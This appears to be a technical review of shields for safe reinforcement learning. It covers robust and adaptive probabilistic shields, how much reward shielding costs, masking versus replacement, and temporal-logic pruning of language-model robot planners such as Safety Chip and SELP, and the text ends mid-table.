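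Size is a problem for the support-based method too. The drone's 15 free cells already have 32,767 possible supports, and the number doubles with each further cell. In *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025) split the environment into parts, compute a shield for each and connect them. They report safe agents in environments a hundred times larger than earlier methods could handle.

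### Shielding against every plausible model

A designer often knows which transitions are possible but not their probabilities. If the rule tolerates some risk, the shield needs at least a bound on the probabilities. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) try every action in every state of a simulator many times and compute an interval for each transition probability. These intervals define a *robust* MDP, which represents all the MDPs whose probabilities lie within them. Their shield has to keep the risk below the safety threshold in all of these MDPs.

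The shield gives the agent a risk budget, which starts at the threshold. With each action, the agent also declares the budget it wants in each possible next state. The shield allows the choice if the expected budget after the step, under the worst probabilities in the intervals, is no more than the current budget.

In the lift example, the threshold is 0.5 and the robot reaches either floor with probability 0.5. The robot could ask for a budget of 1 on floor 1 and 0 on floor 2, which would let it be reckless on floor 1 only. It could also ask for the reverse, or for 0.5 on each floor. It can't have 1 on both, because the average would exceed 0.5. The shield avoids the impossibility theorem of Heck and colleagues because the robot declares its plans for the other floor in advance, whereas their shields receive only the history and the current proposal.

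Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy the shield permits is safe in all the models. They also prove that for every policy that is safe in all the models, the shield permits one with nearly the same expected return, provided each history of merged states corresponds to only one real history. In their Pacman experiments, the shield's model leaves out the coins, which reduces an enormous state space to 4,624 states. The condition still holds because Pacman's path determines which coins are left.

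The guarantee for the real environment holds with the confidence of the intervals, which was 0.95 in the experiments, both during and after learning. Over-blocking comes from the width of the intervals. Suppose that the drone has tried a manoeuvre N times and it has never gone wrong. The upper end of the 95% interval for its failure probability is then

1 − 0.025^(1/N)

which is 0.31 after 10 tries, 0.036 after 100 and 0.0037 after 1,000. If the drone may accept a risk of 0.05, the shield blocks the manoeuvre until the 72nd clean try. For the 95% to cover 1,000 transitions at once, each interval has to be wider, but 207 clean tries are still enough.

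If a shield tolerates no risk, no number of samples is enough to rule out an unsafe transition, because the upper bound on its probability never reaches zero. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore assume either that the designer knows which transitions are possible or that every possible transition has at least a known minimum probability. Under the second assumption, enough samples can rule out a transition that has never occurred.

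They tested the method on two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world with bombs, and Pacman, with 10 to 20,000 samples per state and action. With few samples, the shields reduced the reward, and in the Pacman version with slippery movement no shield could meet the threshold. With more samples, the reward approached that of a shield built from the true probabilities. A shield built from the most likely probabilities, without intervals, often gave more reward when there was little data, but it frequently violated the threshold.

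The robust shields met the threshold in these tests, but each evaluation used only 15 episodes, averaged over three training runs. In ordinary Pacman, the threshold allows failure in 5% of episodes, and one failure in 15 is already 6.7%. The proof is therefore better evidence of safety than these measurements.

### Loosening the shield while the agent learns

Sampling every action is harmless in a simulator, but on a real drone it would mean deliberately flying at the pillar. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) assume that no simulator is available and that the designer knows only which transitions are possible. Their agent collects data as it learns, and the program recomputes the shield every 1,000 episodes. The shield allows an action if the estimated risk over the next 100 steps is at most 0.05,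 assuming the agent acts as safely as possible after that action. If no action qualifies, the shield allows those whose estimated risk is within 0.01 of the lowest.

The shield can handle the intervals in two ways. Suppose an action's risk lies between 10% and 30%, and the limit is 20%. A *robust* shield treats the risk as 30% and blocks the action, while an *optimistic* one treats it as 10% and allows the action.

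A robust shield can keep blocking a safe action however long the agent trains. It blocks actions with little data as well as actions known to be dangerous, and because the agent never takes a blocked action, it never collects the data that could show the action is safe. Brorholt and colleagues avoid this by letting the agent ignore the shield when it explores. At each step, with probability 0.05, the agent takes a random action from the full list, including blocked actions. When they restricted this exploration to allowed actions, agents in two of the five test environments failed to find better routes.

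This gives up the guarantee during training, since an episode of 100 steps contains about five unshielded choices. The shield also ignores past risks, so even perfect estimates would not bound the risk of a whole run. In an aircraft collision-avoidance task, the final policy was unsafe in 8.3% of episodes under the default settings, although the shield's limit was 5%. However, in most environments the agents had about as many violations during training as agents whose shield was computed from the true probabilities.

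How far the shield looks ahead made a large difference in two environments. In Crossroads, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding one with a delayed risk. In Gravity, it collects rewards at checkpoints near a gravity well that can pull it in. The table gives the final policy's average reward and share of unsafe episodes, averaged over 100 training runs.

| Steps the shield looks ahead | Crossroads | Gravity |
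|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9.57, unsafe in 40.1% | 24.61, unsafe in 47.1% |
| 50 | 9.57, unsafe in 40.1% | 19.36, unsafe in 13.2% |
| 100 | 5.12, unsafe in 0.0% | 8.27, unsafe in 4.0% |
| 200 | 5.12, unsafe in 0.0% | 1.24, unsafe in 1.5% |

Updating the shield more often did not reliably help. In Gravity, updating it every 250 episodes gave a reward of −2.32 and no unsafe episodes, while updating it every 2,000 gave a reward of 12.92 and 8.2% unsafe episodes. In Antlion, where an ant has to get around a predator, frequent updates gave a lower reward (−10.74 against 6.06) and more unsafe episodes (9.7% against 4.0%). One possible reason is that an early shield, built from little data, confines the agent to the few routes it has already tried.

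For the same reason, a stricter shield is not always safer. In the aircraft task, some agents with robust shields ended up with less safe policies than agents with optimistic ones. They had found a mediocre route early and visited it often, which narrowed its intervals. Better routes still had wide intervals, so the shield rated them as riskier and kept the agents on the mediocre route. To find a safer route, the agents would have had to take actions that they could not yet show to be safe. Brorholt and colleagues suggest starting with an optimistic shield and tightening it during training, so that the agent would take most of its risks early on. They have not yet tested this.

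## How much reward and task completion do shields cost reinforcement-learning agents?

In most published experiments, shielded agents earn at least as much reward as unshielded ones, and they usually learn faster. A shield only removes options, so an unshielded agent could do anything a shielded one does. But the agents in these experiments train for a limited time, and the benefit of avoiding many serious mistakes can outweigh the loss of options.

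### Three parts of the cost

Studies of shielding usually report the total difference in reward between an agent with a shield and one without. This difference has three parts, which none of the studies described below reports separately. An invented delivery task shows how the parts behave differently.

A drone can take any of three routes to a customer. It earns 100 points if the parcel arrives and loses 3 points for every minute the route takes, whether or not the parcel arrives. The operator requires a crash probability of at most 0.02 per flight.

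| Route | Minutes | Crash probability | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alley | 10 | 0.05 | 95 − 30 = 65 |
| Avenue | 15 | 0.02 | 98 − 45 = 53 |
| Ring road | 25 | 0 | 100 − 75 = 25 |

The *price of the rule* is the gap between the best policy and the best safe policy. Here it is 65 − 53 = 12 points, and no shield that enforces the rule can avoid it. (The drone could also meet the limit by flying through the alley 40% of the time and taking the ring road otherwise, but this earns only 41 points.)

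The *cost of over-blocking* is the difference in reward between the best safe policy and the best policy the shield allows. It is zero for a shield that blocks only the alley. A shield that tolerates no risk also blocks the avenue, which lowers the best achievable reward by another 53 − 25 = 28 points. Blocking a safe action does not always reduce this reward, since a shield that allowed only the avenue would lose nothing by blocking the perfectly safe ring road.

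The *learning difference* arises because agents seldom find the best policy open to them. Suppose that after 500 practice flights an unshielded agent averages 40 points, because it still clips a wall now and then. That is 25 points short of the best policy. An agent whose shield blocks the alley has less to learn and averages 50, only 3 points short of the 53 it could earn. The learning difference is the shielded agent's shortfall minus the unshielded agent's, or 3 − 25 = −22. The three parts add up to the total:

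cost of the shield = price of the rule + cost of over-blocking + learning difference

The next table shows this calculation for two shields. It assumes that an agent restricted to the ring road averages 24 points after 500 flights. It also assumes that, after very long training, both shielded agents reach their best policies and the unshielded agent averages 64 points.

| | Shield blocks the alley | Shield blocks the alley and the avenue |
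|---|---|---|
| Price of the rule | 12 | 12 |
| Cost of over-blocking | 0 | 28 |
| Learning difference after 500 flights | −22 | −24 |
| Total cost after 500 flights | −10 | 16 |
| Learning difference after very long training | −1 | −1 |
| Total cost after very long training | 11 | 39 |

A shield's measured effect on reward depends on when the experiment stops. After 500 flights, the shield that blocks only the alley seems to raise reward by 10 points. After very long training, it lowers reward by 11 points, which is almost exactly the loss caused by the rule itself.

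The reward an agent loses by following a rule also depends on the reward function. If a crash subtracts 500 points, the alley is worth 65 − 25 = 40 points on average, the avenue 53 − 10 = 43, and the ring road still 25. The avenue is now the best route even without the rule, so the rule doesn't reduce the reward. Many of the experiments below penalize violations in the reward, so the best policy in them may already be safe, or nearly so. Their results are weak evidence of how much reward an agent loses when a rule conflicts with the reward function.

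The same loss can count as either of the first two parts, depending on how much risk the operator tolerates. If the operator tolerated none, only the ring road would be safe, and the 28 points lost by blocking the avenue would count as loss from the rule itself. For a shield without a guarantee, such as the δ-shield, the loss from over-blocking can even be negative, because the shield may allow a policy that breaks the rule and earns more than any safe policy.

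### Shielded agents against unshielded ones

In 2017, Alshiekh and colleagues tested their shields in four settings, comparing agents with and without them. In one, a robot on a 9-by-9 grid had to visit coloured regions in a fixed order without crashing into a wall or staying on a bomb for more than two consecutive steps. The shielded robot reached the maximum reward. The unshielded robot also reached it, except when the experimenters used large penalties to try to keep it safe.

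In a driving task, a neural network steered a simulated car clockwise around a block, and the shield could react once the car came within 60 pixels of a wall. The shielded car learned faster and never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training. In Seaquest, the shield made the submarine surface before its oxygen ran out, and kept it from surfacing if it had plenty of oxygen and had not yet picked up a diver. Scores were about the same with and without the shield. In a water-tank task, shielded and unshielded learners both reached an optimal policy, the shielded ones much sooner. The safety rule and any over-blocking must therefore have reduced the final reward by close to zero in that task, so the shield only affected the speed of learning.

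*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2020) reported much larger effects with δ-shields in Pac-Man. The player earned 10 points for each dot and 500 for clearing the maze, and lost 1 point per step and 500 if a ghost caught it. The shield looked ten steps ahead, using a model of the ghosts learned from observations in small mazes. The table gives averages for a training phase of 300 episodes.

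| Maze | Ghosts | Score without shield | Score with shield | Mazes cleared without shield | Mazes cleared with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | −359.6 | 535.3 | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | −195.6 | 253.9 | 4% | 40% |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | −220.8 | −40.5 | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | −129.3 | 339.9 | 0% | 0% |

A shield can raise reward without improving task completion. In the largest maze, the shield raised the score by about 469 points, but neither agent ever cleared it. Jansen and colleagues explain that with three or four ghosts, looking ten steps ahead is not enough to keep the player from being surrounded.

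Two features of the set-up help explain such large gains. First, the scores come from the training phase, so they include the accidents an unshielded agent has while learning. Second, the learner was very simple and used three features of the game: the distance to the nearest dot, whether a collision was imminent, and whether a ghost was one step away. The shield used a model of where every ghost might go, so it added information the learner lacked. A stronger learner would probably have gained less. But information does not fully explain the benefit of shielding, because in Carr and colleagues' experiments on partial observability, an agent gained more from a shield than from receiving the list of allowed actions as an extra input.

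Newer demonstrations use a masked version of proximal policy optimization (PPO), a modern learning algorithm. In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a drone has to deliver a package in a grid with buildings and a second drone. The shield's model assumes that the second drone is actively trying to collide, so the safety guarantee holds however it moves. The agent receives a reward at the goal, a penalty for a collision and a small penalty for each step. Averaged over five runs, the shielded agent converged in a fraction of the time and never collided. The unshielded agent eventually learned to avoid collisions and reached a similar reward, so the worst-case assumption about the other drone had almost no effect on the final reward in this grid.

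Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, describe a similar task, in which an agent must reach a goal without being caught by a patrolling adversary. It earns 1 for reaching the goal and loses 1 if caught and 0.01 per step. The shield tolerates no risk and assumes that the adversary moves in the worst possible way. The shielded agent soon learned to reach the goal, but the unshielded one had not learned to avoid the adversary by the end of training, and its reward stayed low. Both tasks involve a single moving opponent, but by the end of training the shield's benefit was large in this task and roughly zero in the earlier one, mainly because the unshielded agent solved only the earlier task.

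### Strict and loose shields on the same task

Comparing a shielded agent with an unshielded one shows only the total loss in performance. Comparing a strict shield with a loose one on the same task reveals more about over-blocking, because both shields help the agent learn. Some of the earlier studies made this second comparison. Wen and colleagues' robot earned more when they relaxed the limit on the time between its visits, and Brorholt and colleagues' agents earned less when their shield looked further ahead. Heck and colleagues also compared several shields at several thresholds, but they measured the share of actions allowed, not the reward.

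The clearest example is the second drone demonstration in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. A drone delivers a package among buildings, and in every cell the wind has a 5% chance of pushing it in a particular direction. The shield allows an action if the lowest achievable probability of a collision within 20 steps is at most ε. The article compares flying without a shield to flying with shields at ε = 0.00, 0.03 and 0.05.

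- The unshielded agent learned the shortest and narrowest path, which carries a relatively high risk of hitting a building.
- With ε = 0.03 or 0.05, the agent still flew between the buildings but kept a little further from the walls.
- With ε = 0.00, it took the longest path, all the way around the building, and ended up with a lower reward.

The agents with the two looser shields learned faster and collected more reward than the agents with the zero-risk shield or no shield. Collisions decreased as ε decreased.

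Reward drops between ε = 0.03 and ε = 0.00 because the route is longer. An operator who accepts a small risk would consider this over-blocking, while one who accepts none would consider it an unavoidable result of the rule. The agents with the looser shields earned more than the unshielded agent because it learned a worse path. It could have flown the same path as they did and earned the same reward under the same reward function, so longer training or different settings might have closed the gap. Like any shield that ignores past risks, the looser ones do not limit the risk of the whole flight to ε.

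Pranger and Könighofer found little sign of such a trade-off in a second task, where an agent crosses tiles next to a lava pit. On some tiles it slips north or south with probability 0.1, depending on which way the tile tilts. The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for falling into the lava. They trained agents with a shield at a safety threshold of 0.01, with a shield at 0.001, and without a shield, using five runs for each. Agents with either shield earned high reward early in training with few accidents. The unshielded agent reached a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training.

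The threshold ε determines how far the shield keeps the agent from the lava. Where there is dry ground a step or two further away, as there seems to be here, a threshold ten times stricter may lengthen the walk only slightly. The drone in the wind had no such option, since it could rule out a collision only by going around the building. Knowing ε is therefore little help in predicting how much a shield will reduce reward or task completion unless one also knows which alternatives remain.

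Testing several thresholds now takes less computation. Pranger and Könighofer's software, TempestPy, calculates the risk of every action in every state once, before training, and then applies the threshold. Testing another threshold requires another round of training but no further model checking.

A shield can also be more permissive because it covers fewer places. Jansen and colleagues tested this in a warehouse where a fork-lift truck carries packages to the exit while other trucks do the same. The truck earns 20 points for each package it loads and 20 for each it delivers, and loses 1 point per step. It gains 500 points for delivering everything and loses 500 in a collision. The researchers activated the δ-shield only at the crossings nearest the exit, where traffic is heaviest.

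| Crossings shielded | Average score | Rounds completed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −186 | 16% |
| 2 | −27.6 | 31% |
| 4 | 303 | 59% |
| 8 | 420 | 71% |

Shielding more places increased reward here, but the gains shrank until they were very small. At a crowded crossing, an agent whose action is blocked usually waits a moment, while a collision loses the agent 500 points and ends the round. More shielding helps as long as the actions it blocks tend to end in heavily penalized accidents, but it lowers reward once it blocks a route that was worth the risk.

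A shielded agent can also stay safe without completing its task. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies agents that learn from a fixed set of recorded data without trying actions themselves. With small datasets, the worst runs with a shield were better than the average run without one. But in Frozen Lake, a grid with slippery ice and holes, shielded agents trained on little data learned policies that avoided the holes but never reached the goal. Their reward was about zero, which looks good only compared with the negative rewards of agents that fell in. An average reward that includes penalties for accidents can hide this failure to reach the goal, so studies need to report task completion separately.

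### Masking, replacement and projection

How much an agent learns also depends on how its shield intervenes. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three methods. *Masking* offers the agent only safe actions, as a pre-shield does. *Replacement* and *projection* are post-shields. Projection executes the safe action nearest to the agent's choice, while replacement executes some other action, such as a random safe one or the output of a fail-safe controller.

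Suppose an action is a number between −1 and 1, the safe actions are those from −1 to 0.5, and an untrained agent proposes every number with equal probability. A quarter of its proposals are unsafe. Projection replaces each of these with the nearest safe action, 0.5, so the agent tries 0.5 a quarter of the time. A fail-safe controller that always outputs −1 would replace them all with −1. Random replacement spreads them evenly over the safe range, which encourages exploration.

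For a short list of actions, masking removes the unsafe ones and rescales the probabilities of the rest. Continuous actions are harder to mask. Krasowski and colleagues shrink the whole range of actions, keeping its centre fixed, until it fits inside the safe set. In the example, where actions range from −1 to 1 and those up to 0.5 are safe, the largest such range is −0.5 to 0.5. The method halves every proposal, even safe ones, and the agent loses all actions between −1 and −0.5, a third of the safe range. Krasowski and colleagues acknowledge that this form of masking blocks some safe actions by design.

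Krasowski and colleagues' benchmark tested all three methods on balancing an inverted pendulum and on keeping a quadrotor, which could move only in a vertical plane, hovering at a point despite random disturbances. All methods used the same safe set, so the benchmark compares how shields intervene, not how strict they are. It used five variants of common learning algorithms, with ten random seeds for each.

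None of the shielded agents violated the safety rule, while the unshielded agents kept doing so even after they had converged. On the quadrotor, replacing unsafe actions with random safe ones earned more reward on average than projection or masking, and the shield intervened much less often than it did with projection. One possible reason is that projection executes an action on the edge of the safe set, which may leave the quadrotor in a state where the agent's next proposed action is also likely to be unsafe, whereas a random safe action is more likely to take it back towards the middle.

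In other comparisons, the best method varies. According to Krasowski and colleagues' survey, a study of energy systems by Ceusters and co-authors found that fail-safe replacement worked better than random replacement. A driving study by Brosowsky and co-authors found that masking converged slightly faster than projection. Both of Krasowski and colleagues' own tasks reward staying close to a target in the middle of the safe set. Random replacement would probably do worse in a task where the best route runs along the edge of that set.

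### Which action gets the credit

Krasowski and colleagues list four ways an agent can learn from a step in which a post-shield replaces its action, including crediting the reward to its own proposal and punishing the proposal. Suppose again that the corridor robot proposes "east" in cell 4 and the shield executes "stop", for a reward of 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying at the door forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

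- *Naive*: the agent credits "east" with the reward of 1. The estimated value of "east" rises to 10, the same as "stop", and the agent may keep proposing it.
- *Penalty*: the agent credits "east" with the reward minus a penalty. With a penalty of 2, the value of "east" settles at 1 − 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 8, and the agent learns to propose "stop".
- *Safe action*: the agent credits "stop", the action that the shield executed. The estimate for "east" never changes, so the agent gives up on "east" only if it started below 10.
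- *Both*: the agent credits "stop" with 1 and "east" with the penalized reward.

When a shield replaces an agent's proposed action, *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends crediting the reward to the executed action, because otherwise the replacement breaks the link between an action and its reward. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise says that the critic, the part of the agent that estimates the value of actions, should learn from the executed action and not only from the unsafe proposal.

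The benchmark supports this only in part. The penalty gave the highest reward and the lowest intervention rate for both replacement and projection, and even beat the average of the unshielded agents. Crediting the safe action, alone or together with a penalty, seemed to help with projection but reduced the reward with replacement. The learning algorithms may partly explain this. *On-policy* algorithms, such as PPO, improve a policy using actions that the same policy has just chosen, which excludes actions substituted by the shield. *Off-policy* algorithms, such as Q-learning, can learn from actions from any source.

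Punishing unsafe actions did not always help in the experiments of Alshiekh and colleagues. In their 15-by-9 grid, a robot had to visit two regions in a given order while another agent circled the centre. The robot could rank several actions, and the shield executed the first safe one. The robot found the shortest path only when it ranked three actions and was not punished for unsafe ones. Otherwise, it learned a longer path.

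The two results may be compatible. A penalty for every correction discourages an agent from going near danger. This suits a quadrotor that should hover far from any limit, but the short path in the grid may pass close to the other agent. In the delivery task, such a penalty could push an agent from the avenue to the ring road even though the shield allows both. The agent would then lose up to 28 points by being too cautious, and no measure of the shield's permissiveness would show this.

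Ranking actions helps in two ways. The shield can substitute an action the agent already considers good, unless all the ranked actions are unsafe and the shield has to choose for itself. The agent also learns more from each step. If the ranking contains three unsafe actions, the agent can update its estimates for all three and for the action the shield executed, which makes four updates instead of one. Q-learning agents already have such a ranking, and Brorholt and colleagues note that reading off the best allowed action from the estimates is straightforward.

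Politowicz, Mazumder and Liu (2024), in *Safety Through Permissibility*, attribute large differences in learning to which action is credited with the reward. They call an action *permissible* unless it is known that it cannot lead to the best return, a meaning that has little to do with permissiveness. Their shield therefore blocks both unsafe actions and actions that the designer knows to be useless, and it credits the reward to the action that passes the shield. They tested it on three tasks.

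- In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, the shield blocks pushing the cart away from the side to which the pole is tipping once it leans by more than 3 degrees. The agent reached the optimum in 200 episodes, while an unshielded one had not done so after 500.
- In a lane-keeping simulator, the shield reverses the steering if the car is more than halfway to the edge of the road and turning further outwards. The agent converged in 40 episodes, and the unshielded one struggled to find a solution at all.
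- In Flappy Bird, where the player steers a bird through gaps between pipes, it needed 1,550 episodes, compared with 1,750 without a shield.

The agents with a shield precomputed from a safety game, after the method of Alshiekh and colleagues, earned less reward in CartPole and lane keeping and failed to solve Flappy Bird, although they took no unsafe actions there. Politowicz and colleagues give two reasons. Their version of this shield credits the reward to the action the agent proposed, and the agent relied on the shield to stay safe without learning how to act in the states where it ended up. In lane keeping, momentum often carried the car very close to the right-hand edge.

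The comparison does not isolate the effect of credit, because other things differed. In CartPole, the safety rule covered only the pole's angle, although an episode also ends if the cart moves too far to the side. In lane keeping, the precomputed shield used five steering positions instead of a continuous range. Alshiekh and colleagues' own agents credited the executed action in addition to whatever they recorded for the proposed one.

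Politowicz and colleagues write that their shield satisfies minimal interference, but it doesn't in the usual sense, because it deliberately blocks safe actions. It resembles the shield that allows only the avenue. It speeds up learning without reducing reward as long as the designer is right about which actions are useless. If the reward changes, blocking those actions may greatly reduce the reward the agent can earn, a risk that a maximally permissive shield avoids.

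### Exploration and convergence

A shield changes what the agent experiences during training. Early in training, a shielded agent survives longer than an unshielded one, as in the Obstacle world of Carr and colleagues, and spends its time in states that it may need. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, this saves the most samples when rewards are sparse. But the article also notes that visiting unsafe states can help an agent generalize and understand its task, and that a restrictive shield may keep it from finding the best policy. The substitute actions chosen by a post-shield can also slow exploration, which is a reason to pick a substitute close to the agent's proposed action or the agent's own second choice.

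Masking requires a small change to the learning rule. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and arriving in s′, Q-learning adjusts its estimate Q(s, a) towards

r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

where the maximum should cover only the actions a′ that the shield allows in s′. Suppose that in the corridor all estimates start at 20. The robot never takes "east" in cell 4, so the estimate for it stays at 20. If the maximum includes "east", the estimate for "stop" settles at 1 + 0.9 × 20 = 19, almost double the true value of 10. In a larger task, errors like this can draw the agent towards states where the shield blocks many actions.

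Shielding does not stop learning algorithms from converging in the long run. Alshiekh and colleagues prove this by treating the shield as part of the environment, in a model that pairs each environment state with each shield state. A pre-shield removes the unsafe actions from this model, while a post-shield gives each unsafe action the same effect as its substitute. Either way the result is an ordinary MDP, so any algorithm that converges on every MDP also converges with a shield.

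The agent converges to the best policy that the shield allows. In the delivery task, an agent restricted to the ring road eventually earns 25 points, and more training does not recover the 28 lost to over-blocking. The argument also covers only algorithms with a convergence proof. Q-learning with a table of values has one under standard conditions, but algorithms that use deep neural networks generally do not.

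The convergence proof also requires the agent to observe the shield's state, unless the environment's state determines it. In the water tank, whether the valve may switch depends on how long ago it last did. An agent that observes only the water level would find that "close" sometimes closes the valve and sometimes does nothing, with no visible reason. For a rule such as G ¬stairs in the corridor, the robot's position is enough. Alshiekh and colleagues say an advantage of post-shields is that the agent need not know it has a shield. That is true for safety, but for a rule with memory, such as the valve's, the convergence proof does not cover an agent that cannot observe the shield's state.

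The other condition is that the shield's behavior must not change over time. It may choose substitutes at random, but only with fixed probabilities. Shields that adapt during training violate this condition. Brorholt and colleagues recompute their shield as data comes in. Jansen and colleagues propose *iterative weakening*, which lowers δ when the agent stops making progress and restores it once progress resumes. They used it in their experiments but did not test its separate contribution. If such a shield eventually stops changing, the argument of Alshiekh and colleagues applies from that point on.

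## What happens when a shield limits the next steps a language-model planner may choose?

A shielded reinforcement-learning agent can learn what its shield permits over thousands of episodes, but a language model that plans for a robot has usually finished its training and gets one attempt at each task. If a shield removes the step the model would have taken, the rest of the plan depends on the model's second choice and on whether its input includes the reason for the block.

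### Skills and action tokens

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of one. At each point the network computes a number, the logit z, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ exp(z_j)

The program then draws a token according to these probabilities, or takes the most likely one, and adds it to the input for the next round.

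In one of the two common ways to control a robot with a language model, the model chooses from a library of skills such as "walk to bedside table" and "grab book". *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, V B and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual loop. The model breaks an instruction such as "clean the kitchen" into steps, a translation module turns each step into calls to the robot's software, the robot carries them out, and its sensors report the result to the model.

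In the second, a vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction and outputs the robot's movements directly. Many of these models divide movements into a limited number of values and assign a token to each. According to *VSpark* (2026), generating each token takes a full pass through a large network, which limits how often the robot can update its movement.

A shield can block unwanted tokens before the planner chooses by setting their logits to −∞. Their probability becomes zero and the softmax rescales the rest, as with action masking in reinforcement learning. Programmers already use this method to enforce output formats. For example, *VLMs are Native Action Models* (2026) masks every token that would make a movement command malformed and leaves the relative probabilities of the other tokens unchanged. But a well-formed command can still drive a robot arm into a person,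 so a safety mask needs a rule about the world and a record of what has happened so far.

Token masking also needs a list of options to mask. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, describes a second family of models that use flow matching, which turns random noise into a continuous movement. These models have no action vocabulary, so token masking does not apply to them.

### From a rule to a list of allowed steps

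An automaton built from a temporal-logic rule can track which rooms a robot has visited. Suppose a household robot in the kitchen must enter the bedroom before the living room and the living room before the bathroom. The automaton needs three states besides the error state: neither the bedroom nor the living room visited, only the bedroom visited, and both visited. In the first state, "walk to living room" and "walk to bathroom" lead to the error state, so the shield removes them from the planner's options and leaves "walk to bedroom". Once the robot has visited the bedroom, the shield allows "walk to living room" again.

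A shield can also enforce some liveness rules because plans end. If a robot that has been in the hallway must later visit the statue, the shield can remove the step "done" until the robot has visited it. The rule sets no deadline, so the end of the plan serves as one. The robot still never visits the statue if the model keeps adding other steps forever.

The two skill-level systems described below block a step if the automaton has no path from the resulting state to an accepting state, where the rules are satisfied. This is a weaker test than the safety game of Alshiekh and colleagues, because the automaton represents the rules but not the building's layout. Suppose a second rule forbids the gallery, where the statue stands. The automaton still has a path on which "at the statue" becomes true while "in the gallery" stays false, so the shield lets the robot into the hallway. From then on the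 robot cannot satisfy both rules, so this shield, like the late shield in the corridor, blocks too late.

### Pruning with an explanation

In *Plug in the Safety Chip* (Yang, Raman and colleagues, 2023), people stated rules in English and GPT-4 translated each one into linear temporal logic (LTL). The program joined the formulas with "and" and converted the result into one automaton. GPT-4 also planned, choosing one skill at a time. If the automaton rejected a step, the program discarded it and asked GPT-4 to explain the violation, given the rules and the facts that the step would have changed. It then added the explanation to the planner's prompt, and the planner chose again.

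Yang and colleagues give the model an explanation because a mask alone leaves its input unchanged, so the model will probably pick a step similar to the one just blocked.

In one example, the robot must put a book on the bookshelf while following ten rules. The model first proposes "walk to bedside table", but a rule requires the robot to go to the bookshelf first. It then tries to grab the book before switching on the coffee machine, which another rule forbids. After delivering the book, it tries to stop, but the shield blocks this because the robot still has to take the mail to the office table and visit the television. When it tries to stop again, the shield blocks it because the robot must also visit the statue. The plan takes 17 steps with the rules and five without them.

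The main experiments used the June 2023 version of GPT-4 on 20 tasks in VirtualHome, a household simulator, with one to five rules per task. One set of tests had simple rules about the order of visiting four rooms, and the other had more varied rules about handling objects.

| Agent | Success, four rooms | Rules kept, four rooms | Success, objects | Rules kept, objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not given the rules | 90% | 38% | 94% | 30% |
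| Rules in the prompt | 100% | 56% | 100% | 56% |
| Rules in the prompt, reworded by experts | 100% | 54% | 96% | 62% |
| Safety Chip, unchecked formulas | 76% | 84% | 88% | 94% |
| Safety Chip, formulas checked by experts | 98% | 100% | 98% | 100% |

The 100% compliance with the rules is not very informative by itself, because the shield enforced the formulas that defined a violation and read the facts directly from the simulator. The success rate is more informative, and with correct formulas, pruning did not reduce it below that of the agent without rules. But the set-up was favourable, because every task was achievable under its rules and the prompt contained an example with the exact sequence of actions for the task.

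Wrong formulas lowered success much more than pruning did. In the four-room tests, success was 22 points lower when nobody had checked the translations. A mistranslated rule can forbid a step that the task needs, even if the shield is computed correctly.

Yang and colleagues also tested the Safety Chip on a Spot robot, using two tasks with up to ten rules each. It succeeded in 98% of runs and never broke a rule. When the rules were only in the prompt, the model succeeded in 98% of runs but kept the rules in only 34%, and in none of the runs with more than five rules. No agent in these experiments had its actions pruned without also getting an explanation, so the results do not show how much the explanation contributed.

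*LogicGuard* (Gokhale, Srivastava and Bullo, 2025) keeps the verifier and the feedback but adds a second language model, which reads finished runs and proposes new rules as formulas, such as "if the agent has a wooden pickaxe, it does not craft another". The planner, GPT-4.1, receives feedback on which rule it broke and chooses again. On 100 household tasks, Gokhale and colleagues report completion rates 25% higher than the same planner achieved alone.

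Many of these rules deliberately block harmless actions, so as they accumulate they can leave the planner with no allowed action. When that happens, the system falls back on a minimal set of hand-written rules. It also drops any rule that blocks the planner too often, which makes sense for a rule against wasted effort but not for one that keeps a robot off the stairs.

### Pruning without an explanation

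*SELP* (Wu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024; published at ICRA 2025) changes the model's probabilities without telling the model anything. A fine-tuned model first translates a person's English command into linear temporal logic (LTL). To reduce mistakes, the system paraphrases the command 20 times, generates ten formulas from each paraphrase, groups the 200 formulas by logical equivalence and keeps the largest group. On the drone commands, this raised the share of correct translations from 88.4% to 98.0%.

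The planner then writes steps such as "Goto A". In Wu and colleagues' example, the model assigns probabilities of 0.75, 0.19 and 0.04 to landmarks A, B and D, but the rule requires visiting B before A. The program draws A and the automaton rejects it. The program then sets A's probability to zero and divides the others by 0.25, which raises B to 0.76 and D to 0.16. It draws again until a step passes. This gives the same probabilities as masking every unsafe landmark beforehand, but the automaton checks only the landmarks drawn.

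Wu and colleagues tested the planner on two kinds of task, flying a drone through a twelve-room building and sorting coloured blocks into boxes with a robot arm. Each had 500 test commands with one to five constraints. The planner was Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned on tens of thousands of efficient plans. The researchers measured planning time, the share of plans that satisfied the whole command, and the share that completed the task whether or not they met the constraints.

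| Planner | Command satisfied, drone | Task completed, drone | Command satisfied, blocks | Task completed, blocks | Planning time, drone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, no constraint | 37.6% | 78.2% | 30.8% | 66.0% | 2.2 s |
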